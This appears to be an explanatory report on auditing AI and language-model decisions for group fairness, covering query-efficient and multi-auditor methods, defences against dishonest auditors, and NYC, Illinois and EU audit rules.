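An auditor needs to sample at most about 4,800 people from each of two groups to estimate the gap in their approval rates to within 2 percentage points, however many customers the lender has. Sampling works well because one missed person hardly affects an average, but this also makes the result almost useless to a single applicant with a complaint.

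Querying a commercial language model thousands of times can be expensive, especially if the auditor has to repeat the queries after every update. Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Me If You Can*, use fewer queries by choosing them carefully. They measure how well a model ranks cases within each group, for example how often it scores a toxic comment above a harmless one, and estimate the difference between the groups.

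One auditing method trains two small substitute models on the answers the audited model has given so far. Both must roughly reproduce those answers, but one makes the difference between groups as large as possible and the other as small as possible. The true difference should lie between these two values. The auditor then queries the audited model on the cases where the substitutes disagree most, retrains the substitutes, and repeats until they nearly agree.

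| Task | Target error | Queries with the new method | Queries with ordinary stratified sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting toxic comments | 0.02 | 144 | 5,956 |
| Detecting toxic comments | 0.05 | 80 | 452 |
| Guessing occupations from biographies | 0.02 | 340 | 1,748 |
| Guessing occupations from biographies | 0.05 | 148 | 212 |

The largest saving comes from an artificial case, a toxicity model that Hartmann and colleagues deliberately trained to misjudge comments about marginalised groups. The resulting difference was about 0.14. They gave the biographies to GPT-4.1-mini, a commercial model, and found differences of 0.02 to 0.045. An error of 0.05 is larger than any of those differences, so only the stricter target would be of much use there.

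The researchers also counted queries until the estimate came close enough to the true difference, which they already knew. A real auditor doesn't know it and has to use the gap between the substitute models to decide when to stop. The method also reduces only the number of queries, so the auditor still needs a large collection of cases labeled with the correct answer and each person's group.

### Several auditors and the problem of trust

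A single auditor may not have enough suitable cases. A hospital holds records of its own patients and an employer holds its own applications, and neither can freely share them. Biswas and colleagues propose that several auditors query the same language model and each share only four counts: how many people they tested from each of two groups, and how many in each group got the positive decision. The auditors can then add up the counts and compute the statistical parity gap across all the cases.

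Averaging the auditors' separate results could be badly wrong. Suppose two employers test the same model.

| | Approved in group A | Approved in group B | Gap (A minus B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer 1 | 80 of 100 | 9 of 10 | −10 points |
| Employer 2 | 2 of 10 | 30 of 100 | −10 points |
| Both together | 82 of 110 (74.5%) | 39 of 110 (35.5%) | +39 points |

Each employer finds that the model favours group B, but over all 220 people it approves group A twice as often as group B. The Berkeley admissions data had a similar pattern. The combined figure is the right one for statistical parity, but someone who regards the choice of employer as legitimate would still want to see each employer's figures.

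In a simulation with 20 auditors, Biswas and colleagues varied how much the auditors' cases differed. When the cases were much alike, the middle 90 percent of the auditors' separate estimates of the gap spanned 0.14. When the cases were very different, that span was 1.81, even though a gap can only range from −1 to 1, and many auditors found a gap in the wrong direction.

Adding up counts works only if the auditors are honest. In another simulation, where the true gap was −0.23, two dishonest auditors among 22 could invent counts that made the model look fair, and a third pushed the estimated gap past zero. To counter this, Biswas and colleagues divide the audit into rounds with a fixed number of queries, which limits how much anyone can report at once. Each auditor then gives less weight to colleagues whose counts are inconsistent from round to round. Honest auditors' counts are more consistent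 because they keep drawing from the same collection of cases, while a dishonest auditor has to keep adjusting the numbers to cancel out everyone else's.

With this defence, a clearly or moderately unfair model never passed as fair, even when 49 percent of the auditors were dishonest. Models close to the limit were harder to judge, because a small shift changes the verdict. The researchers assume that the dishonest auditors don't cooperate and that the company can't recognise an audit query. The first assumption seems optimistic if the same company is paying all the dishonest auditors.

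Two hospitals can add up their counts without showing each other any records. This would not work for individual fairness, because someone has to see both patients' records to compare a patient in one hospital with a patient in the other.

### What the law requires

Audit laws have so far concentrated on group rates. New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* applies to automated tools that substantially assist or replace human decisions about hiring and promotion. Employers who use one must get an independent audit every year, publish the results and notify candidates (Timko and Schmidt, *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*). The audit covers sex, race and ethnicity. *Null Compliance* (2024) avoids the law's term "bias audit" because these audits measure only disparate impact, meaning unequal effects on groups whatever the employer's intention.

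The city's rules divide each group's selection rate by the rate of the group selected most often. If the invented university were an employer, its single cutoff at 70 would give group 0 a ratio of 15.9 / 50 = 0.32. Equal opportunity would give 0.45, and statistical parity would give 1. Employers need not act on a low ratio, according to National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*. It could still become evidence in a lawsuit, since New York State expressly recognised claims of disparate impact in December 2025. The federal government, by contrast, has told its agencies to give such cases low priority.

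Compliance has been poor. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) collected every audit they could find up to November 2024, 116 in total. Only about 2 percent of Fortune 500 companies had published one. Employers have wide discretion to decide whether the law covers their tools, and many don't record applicants' race and gender, as PYMNTS reported in *Cornell University Finds Few Companies Disclosing AI Influence on Hiring*.

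In December 2025 the state comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The responsible agency promised to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that by November 2026 the agency had a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division. It lists algorithmic decision-making among the agency's priorities.

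Illinois restricts both the outcomes and the inputs of AI used by employers. According to National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026), since January 2026 employers there may not use AI in ways that have the effect of discriminating against a protected group, or use ZIP codes as a proxy for one. The ban on ZIP codes is easier to check. An auditor would have to examine outcomes to catch a system that has learned much the same thing from commuting distance.

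The EU's AI Act is broader and less specific about measurement. It requires providers of high-risk systems to detect, prevent and correct biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, but it doesn't say which definition of fairness to use. For most stand-alone high-risk systems, providers may assess their own compliance. In the summer of 2026 the EU postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products (Pala, *EU adopts new AI rules, postpones high-risk obligations*, 2026). The 2027 date applies to education, according to The Decoder's *Europe's answer to AI regulation complexity*, so a real university would have until then to comply.

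The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made these changes, gives late technical standards as one reason for the delay. It also widens an exception that lets organisations process sensitive personal data, such as ethnic origin, to find and correct bias. The exception used to cover only providers of high-risk systems, but now also covers organisations that use those systems and the providers and users of other AI systems, only where the processing is strictly necessary and under strict safeguards. Without such data, an auditor can't compare approval rates between ethnic groups or calculate what a person's record would have been if they had belonged to another group.
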